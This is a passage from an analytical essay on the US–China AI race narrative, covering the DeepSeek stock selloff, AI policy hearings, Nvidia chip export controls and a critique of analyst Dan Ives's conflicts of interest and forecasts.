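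Others saw a sign of overbuilding. Brian Jacobsen of Annex Wealth Management said a better, cheaper model could mean less demand for chips, power stations and data centres. JPMorgan's analysts warned that the AI investment cycle might be overhyped, according to Kaohoon International's *DeepSeek Sparks Selloff, Analysts Split on AI's Future*. Venture investors told Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025), in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning*, that the episode was a "gut check". Robert Trager of Oxford University put this view most precisely, arguing that spending ten times as much to be first isn't worth it if another company can copy the leaders soon afterwards and capture most of the gains. This also counts against the idea of a winner-take-all prize, on which the race narrative depends.

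Most brokers told their clients to hold or buy more. Cantor's analysts recommended Nvidia and expected the industry to want "more compute, not less", according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Bernstein kept its "Outperform" ratings on Nvidia and Broadcom. Dan Ives of Wedbush called the fall a "golden buying opportunity". Jefferies' analysts called the fall overdone but also described a scenario in which companies cut AI spending in 2026.

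Many of these people had already recommended the shares. Barchart counted 43 analysts whose consensus on Nvidia was "Strong Buy", with an average price target about 40% above the market price. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, also advised buying. Carew and colleagues reported that Synovus owned almost a million Nvidia shares, and so lost nearly $24 million that day. Morgan argued that DeepSeek's model was no threat to Nvidia because it ran on phones and PCs rather than in data centres. He was mistaken, because DeepSeek's phone app sends each question to a data centre.

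### The repeal of Biden's AI order

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on the day of the fall that R1 showed the race would be very competitive. He added that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which he said had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own.

The dates rule out DeepSeek's R1 as a cause of Trump's decision to revoke Biden's AI order. He revoked it on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released the model, to fulfil a campaign pledge, according to the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*. In his order that week, Trump blamed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that threatened American leadership, as RFID Journal's *DeepSeek Emergence Comes as Trump Focuses on AI* reported. The race was therefore part of the official reasoning, but DeepSeek became part of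 that reasoning only afterwards.

Sacks's comparison with China was also weak. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. Biden's order required little of a developer like DeepSeek. Its main requirement for general-purpose models was that developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share safety test results with the government. Even if all of DeepSeek's chips had run at their theoretical top speed, V3 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold. An American company could have trained the same model without filing a report. Sacks could fairly worry that the order was a first step towards stricter rules, but that doesn't explain how China caught up.

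Trump was less alarmed than Sacks. On Monday the president called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Later, when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called it "a very good development", because AI would be cheaper than people had expected. The Internet Governance Project (2025) praised the answer as pragmatic.

### The April hearing

On 8 April 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Allen remarked that people had mentioned Sputnik "maybe a dozen times". Nearly everyone drew a lesson from Sputnik, but the lessons conflicted.

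Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called R1 a Sputnik moment and asked Congress to override state AI laws or impose a moratorium on them. He counted 958 AI bills pending that morning, most in the states, and said that if "fear-based policies" slowed American AI, "China wins". The chairman, Jay Obernolte, agreed with him about the states but warned that Congress "can't preempt something with nothing". Six weeks later the House passed the ten-year moratorium with no federal law to replace the state rules. Obernolte's AI task force had devoted a chapter to pre-emption the year before, so DeepSeek at most made an existing plan seem more urgent.

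Allen recalled that the United States had responded to Sputnik by creating NASA and passing a 1958 law to train far more engineers. Democrats complained that the Trump administration was cancelling research grants. April McClain-Delaney said that NIST, the federal agency that develops ways to test AI, had fired more than 70 staff that year. Analysts at Raymond James and Evercore had predicted in January that DeepSeek would lead to more federal spending on AI.

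Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that the comparison with Sputnik was incomplete. Americans couldn't use the Soviet rocket, but they could download R1. Soviet rockets could lift 50 times as much as American ones, whereas DeepSeek's models were still behind American models. DeepSeek had also used American chips, which gave Washington a way to slow it down.

Obernolte also cited an evaluation in which DeepSeek's model was the worst of those tested at blocking information about biological weapons. The chairman concluded that America must lead with "light-touch" governance. But the finding supports testing every powerful model before release, including American ones, at least as strongly. Allen, who also wanted America to win, asked for "real regulation" of worst-case risks such as AI-made bioweapons, and softer guidance for everything else.

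### Chip controls, argued both ways

On 29 January, two days after the crash, leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the White House that DeepSeek had made extensive use of Nvidia's H20, which the export rules did not cover, and asked officials to consider restricting the chip. The same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued instead that the rules might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing more efficiently.

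The case for controls was the better documented of the two. DeepSeek's chief executive had said in 2024 that the controls were the company's biggest problem, ahead of money or talent. Allen blamed the rules' design for DeepSeek's success, because for about a year Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a chip it had adjusted to fall just below the limits. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University estimated that the controls had cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15%, and thought they might need another year or two to have much effect. That is a reason for patience, but it also makes the case for the policy hard to disprove, since its defenders can always ask for more time. Scarcity probably did encourage DeepSeek to economise, as Brookings argued, but a lab with the same talent and more chips would presumably have built a better model.

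Both sides got some of what they wanted. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped Biden's Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries, saying it would burden companies and damage relations with other governments. PC Gamer quoted Sacks's view that China was only three to six months behind and that officials could easily check on two-ton server racks abroad. The government required export licences for the H20 in April, then relented in July. The clearest direct response to DeepSeek was much narrower. NASA and the US Navy banned it from their devices over data privacy concerns.

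DeepSeek remained useful to the House Select Committee on China for at least a year. On 16 April 2025 the committee published a report accusing the company of spying and of evading export controls (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). In January 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, was still citing the company in a letter about Nvidia's exports (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

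### The three interpretations in December 2026

The brokers who told clients to buy were right about the shares. Nvidia was worth $2.9 trillion after the crash, according to Quartz, and $5 trillion in October 2025. Spending also kept rising. In early 2025 the consultancy Bain described a scenario in which each large cloud provider would spend $65–85 billion a year. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The increase is consistent with the Jevons paradox, but companies would also keep spending if they feared coming third. It also doesn't prove that they will recover the money. The fall in AI shares that nearly destroyed Aschenbrenner's fund in July 2026 began with the same doubts about returns.

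National defeat now looks like the least accurate description of January 2025. Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, called the episode a Sputnik moment "that sputtered". In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The day after the crash, Sacks had put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, and in April 2025 Fist put it at about six. Both figures were rough judgements, so the lead may have shrunk or hardly changed. China has neither overtaken the American companies nor fallen too far behind to catch up, although a three-month lead may now represent more progress than it did when AI was improving more slowly.

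Sacks repeated this argument in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and it beat the leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks blamed bans on new data centres and a push to require federal approval before models are released. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. But the approval scheme was only a proposal, so it can't have slowed the models that Kimi K3 beat. American companies had built those models while the White House was largely following Sacks's advice. A slow approval process could still delay their future models, and an American rule can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing a dangerous model that anyone can download.

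## Dan Ives at Wedbush: an analyst, his race claims and his fund (2025–2026)

Dan Ives, who called the DeepSeek fall a "golden buying opportunity", was then head of technology research at Wedbush Securities, a Californian broker and investment bank. He is probably Wall Street's best-known AI optimist. In January 2026 he covered 45 stocks and rated 41 of them "Outperform" and none "Underperform", according to the *Barron's* investigation *He's Wall Street's Biggest Showman. Should You Trust Him?* Sell-side analysts must disclose conflicts of interest when they recommend a share, even on television. The law required less of PwC's forecasters and of Andreessen as an essayist. But the disclosure rules barely cover what an analyst says about America and China, which is also the hardest part of Ives's commentary to check.

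### A lead "for the first time in 30 years"

On 27 August 2026, just after Nvidia announced that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled, Ives told CNBC that the United States "actually has the lead" over China in technology "for the first time in 30 years". He credited Nvidia, the software company Palantir and the hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud data centres.

Ives had put forward a more modest version of the idea three years earlier, in a note about China losing ground in the AI race that Fortune (2023) covered in May 2023. He wrote that clients in Asia were putting more time and money into American technology shares, with "more rotation away from China Big Tech". The note already tied a country's standing to a decision about which shares to own. By August 2026 he was claiming an American lead rather than a Chinese loss of ground, and the comparison spanned thirty years.

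Two days after the broadcast, the investment site 24/7 Wall St. published *The U.S. Took the Tech Lead From China* (South, 2026). South attributes the claim to Ives in the article, but the headline presents it as fact. South also called him "Wedbush's Dan Ives", though Wedbush (2026) had announced his departure on 1 July. CNBC's caption had named his new firm, Yorkville Ives, and South had written about the move on the day of the interview.

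A later call spread the same way. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, and Ives called the fall a "golden buying opportunity" in a note. CNBC reported the note on 6 November. On 18 November, Insider Monkey's *Dan Ives’ Top 10 AI Revolution Stock Picks* (2026), a list of shares from the fund that carries his name, opened with it. The line "Author disclosure: None" under the article refers to the site's writer, but a hurried reader could easily think it covers Ives.

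Investment sites have their own reasons to repeat Ives's forecasts. 24/7 Wall St. placed an advertisement for a free list of ten AI stocks inside both of South's articles, and a confident forecast that names companies suits that business. To South's credit, the 27 August article also compared the shares Ives had recommended with the fund's filings, which few summaries do.

### Was China ahead before?

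Taken literally, Ives's claim means that China led the United States in technology from about 1996. But SMIC, now China's largest chipmaker, was founded only in 2000. American companies dominated processors, operating systems and the early internet, and later search engines, smartphone software and cloud computing. Washington's October 2022 restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China made sense only because Chinese companies could not make equivalents.

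The best evidence for a Chinese lead comes from counts of scientific papers. In March 2023 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found China ahead in 37 of 44 fields, including defence, space and robotics, according to Fortune (2023). The US State Department paid for part of the study. The institute ranked countries by their share of the most-cited research, which shows where new knowledge comes from but is a poor guide to who sells the products. In 2024 it extended the count back two decades and found that the United States led in 60 of 64 fields in 2003–2007, while China led in 57 of the 64 in 2019–2023. On this measure the United States lost its lead to China, the reverse of what Ives told CNBC.

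Measures of funding favour the United States. Flanders-China described an index that puts the United States ahead by a shrinking margin and gives considerable weight to public and private funding, which trackers of research output leave out. Comparisons of AI alone are closer. TIME's *6 Graphs That Show Who’s Really Winning the US–China AI Race* finds American leads that could prove fragile, and Wilkins, in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, quoted the finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap in December 2026 falls between these two assessments.

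Ives could defend the claim that America leads in AI in 2026, especially in chips and spending, but the thirty-year claim is much harder to defend. He may have been thinking of areas where Chinese companies pulled ahead, such as 5G network equipment, batteries and solar panels. Nvidia and Palantir don't make any of those, so their success could not have reversed that lead.

### The tariff warning

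During the interview, the CNBC anchor interrupted with a Politico report that the Trump administration was considering tariffs on chips, laptops, games consoles and data-centre servers. Ives answered that "the one that ultimately wins is China tech and Huawei". Huawei, a telecoms company, makes the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips.

This claim has a reasonable argument behind it. Most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so American data centres would pay the tariff on them. At 25%, a company with $100 million to spend would get $80 million of equipment, while a Chinese company's costs would stay the same. Over several years that could slow the American build-out.

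Another of Ives's claims weakens the warning, however. South reported his estimate that demand for Nvidia's chips was about twelve times supply, and that supply would not catch up until late 2028 or early 2029. If that is right, Nvidia will sell every chip it can get made, even with a tariff. American buyers would pay more, and some chips might go to data centres in other countries. Huawei would gain little, because it sells most of its AI chips in China, where an American import tariff does not apply.

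Ives was using the AI race narrative to argue against tariffs, which would also have hurt the companies he recommends. But the tariffs were Trump's policy, and an affiliate of Ives's new partner advises the Truth Social Funds, which Trump's media company backs. Ives told Lichtenberg (2026), in *I’m an example of what I’ve preached*, that those funds have no connection with his firm. He criticised the president's plan on television despite any link there may have been.

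### What a famous analyst earns for a broker

If a pension fund that reads a broker's research buys a million shares through the firm at a commission of three cents each, the broker earns $30,000. Investment banking pays far more. Underwriters commonly keep about 7% of the money raised in a medium-sized American initial public offering, so a company that raises $100 million pays its banks about $7 million. A firm may not promise good coverage in exchange for banking business, but companies know which firms' analysts appear on television.

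Ives's fame gave Wedbush another source of income. On 4 June 2025 it unveiled the Dan IVES Wedbush AI Revolution ETF. An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, is a basket of shares that investors can trade like a single share, and this one tracks about 30 companies that Ives thinks will define AI. It passed $1 billion in assets within six months. South (2026), in *When Dan Ives Names the Next AI Winners*, gives the annual charge as 0.75% and the net assets on 30 April 2026 as $996.99 million:

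$996.99 million × 0.0075 = $7.48 million a year

That is slightly more than the banks' fee in the flotation example, and Wedbush collects it every year, though it has to cover the fund's running costs. An investor with $10,000 in the fund pays $75 a year, compared with about $20 in the best-known fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100.

Ives did not receive a share of Wedbush's fee from the fund. Wedbush paid him a flat annual fee for his name and likeness, banned him from owning the fund or its stocks, and said an "information barrier" separated him from the unit that ran it, Dow Jones reported. Growth in the fund would not have raised his fee that year, although it would presumably have made his name worth more at the next negotiation. Wedbush's own fee did depend on the fund's size. The six shares Ives recommended on CNBC made up 26% of the fund in April, so a 10% rise in all six would add only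 about $194,000 to Wedbush's annual fee. New investors matter much more to the firm, because each extra $100 million brings in $750,000 a year.

The fund bets on Chinese AI as well as American AI. Its May 2026 fact sheet lists Alibaba, which builds some of China's leading AI models, at 4.53% of assets, almost the same share as Nvidia at 4.54%.

Ives had interests besides the fund. In September 2025 he became chairman of Eightco Holdings, which buys a cryptocurrency linked to World, Sam Altman's project to verify people's identity by scanning their eyes. Eightco's shares rose 3,000% when it announced his appointment and its plan to buy the currency, but by late January 2026 they had fallen 97% from their peak. Ives has called the company "undervalued". He also advised Zeta Global, a marketing-software company, and a venture fund named after him and another technology optimist, Gene Munster.

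Eightco also gave Ives access to politicians. As its chairman he met Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for a moratorium on state AI laws, and by his own account "many" other senators. He wrote afterwards that it was "Great to be driving the AI, ORBS, and Crypto vision on Capitol Hill" (ORBS is Eightco's ticker symbol). This access does not reach the second of the four steps of influence, because no official is known to have cited his claims as a result.

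His new firm brings the conflicts closer together. Yorkville Securities (2026) described it in a launch announcement of 15 July 2026 as a "modern merchant bank" that would write research, advise companies, raise capital for them and invest its own money beside its clients. Ives told Lichtenberg that there would be a "Chinese wall" between research and banking. Integrity Research's *Former Wedbush Analyst Dan Ives Starts Merchant Bank Yorkville Ives & Co* points out that such a wall is hard to maintain in a firm of 10 to 20 people. Research from a firm that size will hardly affect Nvidia or Microsoft, but a favourable note from Ives could matter a great deal to the companies Yorkville Ives wants as clients, which are small and struggle to get investors' attention.

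### What a note must disclose, and what viewers hear

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation AC (for "analyst certification"), adopted in 2003, requires analysts to certify in every research note that the views are their own and to state whether any of their pay depends on those particular views. If it does, the note must give the source and amount and warn that the payment may have influenced the recommendation. An analyst can meet these requirements and still have a serious conflict of interest, because people often sincerely believe what is in their financial interest.

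Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, deals with the conflicts. Bankers may not approve research or set analysts' pay, and analysts may not help to pitch for banking business. The firm must also disclose interests in each note, including any shares in the company that the analyst owns, any stake of 1% or more that the firm holds, recent or expected banking fees from the company, and any other important conflict that the analyst knows about.

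On television the analyst must still mention the main conflicts aloud, but much of the rest disappears:

| Information | Research note | Television interview | News summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate that the views are the analyst's own | Printed in the note | Signed every quarter and kept on file | No duty |
| Analyst's own shares in the company | Required | Required | No duty |
| Company is a client of the firm | Required | Required if the analyst knows | No duty |
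| Other important conflicts | Required | Required if the analyst knows | No duty |
| Method and risks behind a price target | Required | Not required | No duty |
| Share of the firm's ratings that are "buy" | Required | Not required | No duty |

FINRA's disclosure rules apply to the analyst and the broker, so a producer who cuts a disclosure from a clip doesn't break them, and neither does a website that summarises a note without the disclosure pages at the back.

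Rule 2241's disclosure requirements largely don't cover claims about nations. Written commentary on economic, political or market conditions does not count as a research report, and an interview counts as a public appearance only if the analyst gives an opinion on a stock. Ives could therefore say on CNBC that America leads China without disclosing anything, but he had to disclose any important conflict once he named the companies that would profit.

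The third safeguard was a settlement with the big banks. Regulators had found that star analysts such as Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch and Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney published views they did not hold, to please companies. Both men settled in 2003 without admitting or denying the findings. That year ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate research from banking more strictly than the general rules required, for example by having compliance staff sit in on many conversations between analysts and bankers. Two more firms joined in 2004, including Thomas Weisel Partners. Ives now cites that firm's founder as a model for his own bank.

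The settlement never applied to Wedbush, and the SEC scrapped it in December 2025. Rule 2241 still applies to every broker that publishes research and contains much of what the settlement introduced, so the practical change may be small. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, disagrees and expects "a fresh set of scandals involving Wall Street's research".

### How the rules worked in Ives's case

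*Barron's* found that Wedbush's research reports did not regularly disclose Ives's roles at Eightco and Zeta or his connection with the fund. Experts told *Barron's* that the arrangement seemed to contradict FINRA's rules, though this was their opinion, not a regulator's finding. Mark Bradshaw of Boston College, who has published more than two dozen studies of analysts' research, had never seen a comparable combination of roles. Wedbush responded that it had robust policies on conflicts and that *Barron's* was conflating separate matters.

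Whether Ives had to disclose his job at Zeta in his Salesforce notes was a matter of judgement. Zeta competes with Salesforce, which Ives covered. In a November 2025 interview with Zeta's chief executive, he called the company "almost like a step ahead" of a Salesforce product. On 1 December he wrote that Salesforce would leave his list of 30 AI winners. Three days later he kept his "Outperform" rating on the stock, in a note that did not mention Zeta. The specific items in Rule 2241 cover ties to the company under review, so a job with its competitor has to be disclosed only if it counts as an important conflict. His advice doesn't clearly point to bias, since dropping Salesforce from the list helped Zeta but keeping the rating did not.

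South found no disclosure of the fund in the public clip of the August interview, but the full broadcast may have contained one. Ives had left Wedbush, which still ran the fund. If he was still receiving the licence fee, viewers had good reason to want to know. In July Yorkville Ives was waiting for FINRA's permission to publish research, so Rule 2241 may not yet have applied to him. FINRA's general rule on communications would have applied, and it also requires brokers' staff to disclose important conflicts when they recommend shares in public.

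### Research on optimistic analysts

Economists have found that optimism helps analysts' careers. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, compared analysts' earnings forecasts with their later careers. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious broker, but among equally accurate analysts, the optimists did better. For analysts covering shares their own firm had underwritten, career moves depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, found that analysts' pay rose with public recognition and contributions to banking, but found no link between pay and the accuracy of earnings forecasts.

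Kadan, Madureira, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the reforms of the early 2000s, analysts whose firms had banking ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend it, though they were still reluctant to criticise it. But the reforms did not curb analysts' general optimism, which is still strong. In August 2026, 58 of the 61 ratings on Nvidia that South counted were some kind of "buy", so a client can learn almost nothing from a "buy" on Nvidia about how one analyst differs from the rest.

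The usual defence is that everybody knows Ives is an optimist. He has been loudly optimistic for 25 years, so a fund manager can adjust for it and use his notes for their detail on demand and spending. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) tested this idea in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* by comparing large and small trades after analysts' recommendations. Large traders discounted the advice, especially when the analyst's firm had underwritten the shares, while small traders took it literally. So the defence works for Wedbush's institutional clients but much less well for people watching CNBC. Ives told Lichtenberg that ordinary investors now have a bigger "seat at the table" and are far better informed than they used to be. If so, the gap between large and small investors may have narrowed since 2007.

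Better disclosure might not close this gap. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes experiments in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough to make up for the exaggeration.

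### Scoring the calls

The stronger defence of Ives is that anyone can check his calls against share prices. These four cover the period from the DeepSeek fall to late August 2026:

| Call | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek fall is a buying opportunity (27 January 2025) | Nvidia up 77% by 26 August 2026 | S&P 500 up about 29% |
| Launch of the fund (June 2025) | Up 30.5% by late January 2026 | Nasdaq Composite up 21.7% |
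| The fund's companies will keep leading (2026) | Up 21% by 27 August | Nasdaq 100 fund up 16% |
| Salesforce will outperform (4 December 2025) | Down 22% in 2026 by 26 August | Nasdaq 100 fund up 16% |

Three of the four came out well. The record somewhat overstates his skill, because AI shares did very well in this period and anyone who is always optimistic looks skilful when prices rise. The results also depend on the dates chosen. The fund was up 27% for the year on 12 June, according to a headline on 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dan IVES Wedbush AI Revolution ETF* page, so somebody who bought it that day had lost about 5% by 27 August. South gives year-to-date results for four of the six shares he recommended on CNBC. CrowdStrike had risen 61%, but Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft had all done worse than the Nasdaq 100 fund.

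Funds of this kind also have a poor history. Ben-David, Franzoni, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* that specialised ETFs lost about 30% over their first five years, after adjusting for risk, mainly because providers launch them when the shares they hold are already popular and expensive. The Ives fund has done better so far, but it is only eighteen months old.

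It is too early to judge the November 2026 call. Ives's forecast was less optimistic this time, since he thought the Democrats' midterm win could bring the peak in Big Tech's capital spending growth forward to 2027 from 2028 or 2029. He still gave the same three-word advice as he had after DeepSeek. An analyst who calls every large fall a chance to buy will be right as long as the market recovers, but his advice won't warn clients of a fall from which it doesn't.

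Nobody can score the claim about China even this roughly, because Ives gave CNBC no measure of technological leadership and no date by which the claim could prove wrong. For Salesforce, he has given prices and ratings. He could still defend the China claim by citing Nvidia's sales if a Chinese model overtakes the American ones next year, or by citing the American models if Nvidia's sales fall.

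## Nvidia's chip sales to China: the reversals of 2025

Nvidia, whose shares Ives recommends, would earn more if it could sell freely to China. In 2025 the US government changed its position on those sales three times. In April it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. That summer it allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump approved sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. Supporters and opponents of the sales both said they wanted America to win the AI race.

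### What the 2022 controls restricted

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require a licence for sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so both speeds matter. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips. Officials said China would use the chips for weapons and surveillance, but they also wanted to stay ahead. Schmidt's commission had called in 2021 for a lead of two generations. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that this was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible".

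Nvidia designed the H800, which DeepSeek used, to meet the export limits by slowing the links between chips. After officials tightened the rules in 2023 to cover the H800, Nvidia made the H20. The analyst Richard Windsor, quoted by Mobile World Live, put the H20's computing throughput at about 14% of the H100's. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

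### From the H20 to the H200

| Date | US decision | Money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | $4.5 billion charge for Nvidia |
| July–August 2025 | H20 licences, with 15% of revenue for the government | About $60 million of sales |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow the H200 for approved customers | 25% for the government |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licences | $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to 25 October |

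Nellis of Reuters reported that by early 2025 Chinese companies were ordering more of Nvidia's H20 chips to run DeepSeek's models. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) told shareholders in a filing that officials were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

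Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, or about 15% of the revenue it would otherwise have had.

In July Nvidia said that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in a quarter, according to Fortune (2025), which would have given the government $750 million. Fortune also reported her saying that officials had published no regulation to put the arrangement into law. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a court might have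 struck it down. Meanwhile Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s under the licences, 15% of which is $9 million.

The H200 is roughly seven times as powerful as the H20 by Windsor's measure, because it matches the H100's throughput. On 8 December, weeks after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. The government's share rose to 25%, and officials found a legally safer way to collect it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, so the government had Nvidia bring them into the United States first and collected the 25% there as an import tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

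### The licences at the start of November 2026

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In July it approved three more buyers of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told Congress that month that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

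By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Washington let ByteDance and Tencent buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but by August each had received only about 10,000. China wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers could grow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld permission for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

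That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its $2.4 billion of sales that quarter would be only $4,000 a chip, while a much weaker Nvidia card lists for about $11,400. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources' number is too high. Nvidia stopped all H200 shipments to China later in November.

### Winning by denying chips

Six days before Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Congress to block them. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

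Chhabra argues that pressure on China can work in compute because that is the only area where it trails badly. He thinks China is ahead in electricity, because it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what America added. China also trains more scientists and engineers, and its manufacturing base is more than twice the size of America's. Chhabra compared loosening the controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization.

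Many members of Congress from both parties agreed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of using export controls as "a bargaining chip". Bill Huizenga, a Republican, attacked Kessler over a loophole that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Some also defend containment on safety grounds. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has argued that a lead over China would give American developers time to be careful. By that reasoning, selling China a million H200s would leave them less time.

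### Winning by selling chips

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory in the AI race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Nvidia called the export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer.

The argument for selling to China applies Arthur's theory of lock-in to a country. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and each program written for it makes Nvidia's chips more useful. If Chinese programmers have to use Huawei's chips instead, they will improve Huawei's software, which Huawei can then offer to the rest of the world. Sales to China would also take revenue from Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that the aim of the sales was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

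Chhabra also wanted other countries to run American models on American chips. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about China and about when the race will end. If AI that can dominate all rivals is a few years away, software habits hardly matter and a shortage of chips could decide the outcome. If AI is more like electricity and will spread over decades, as Sacks tends to think, market share matters more, and China has time to build its own chips anyway.

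### What Chinese output and demand show

China is short of good chips. Chhabra said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best. At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, cited an estimate that American chips' lead over Huawei's would grow from five times to seventeen times by 2027. His testimony, FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), also quoted a leading Alibaba scientist who saw at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years. Chinese researchers who make such statements may want to persuade Beijing to let them import chips, but they are also admitting weakness in public.

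Chhabra's estimate that American-designed chips are "likely" made in quantities two orders of magnitude greater than China's looks too high. He cited Kessler's June 2025 testimony that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and a hundred times that is 20 million. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $39 billion in one quarter of 2025, enough for about two million chips at $20,000 each, or eight million a year. Google and AMD add more, but probably not the 12 million needed to reach 20 million. A ratio of thirty or forty would still be a huge advantage.

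Chinese demand supports the same conclusion. An H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a weaker workstation card that the rules allow. At list price, the orders total over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

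Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia called the curbs "outdated" when those orders became public. But Nvidia's own output was the limit for this card, because Chinese customers had ordered more than six million and the company could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027.

Beijing's policies have done the most to weaken the diffusion argument. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, but the government won't let them become dependent on Nvidia. A Chinese industry official quoted by Pottinger said that imports would help the country "catch up better". China has also put an estimated $145 billion into its chip industry since 2014, eight years before the controls began, so American sales were unlikely to end that investment.

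Supporters of diffusion were right that the controls would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said the controls had cut its share of China's AI data-centre market from near monopoly to effectively nothing. In August, James (2026) concluded in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the chips had come too late because Chinese products were taking over the market. Huawei now has the customers it needs to improve its software. Some of them would have bought from Nvidia without the controls, though Beijing's limits on imports suggest that it would eventually have pushed Nvidia out anyway.

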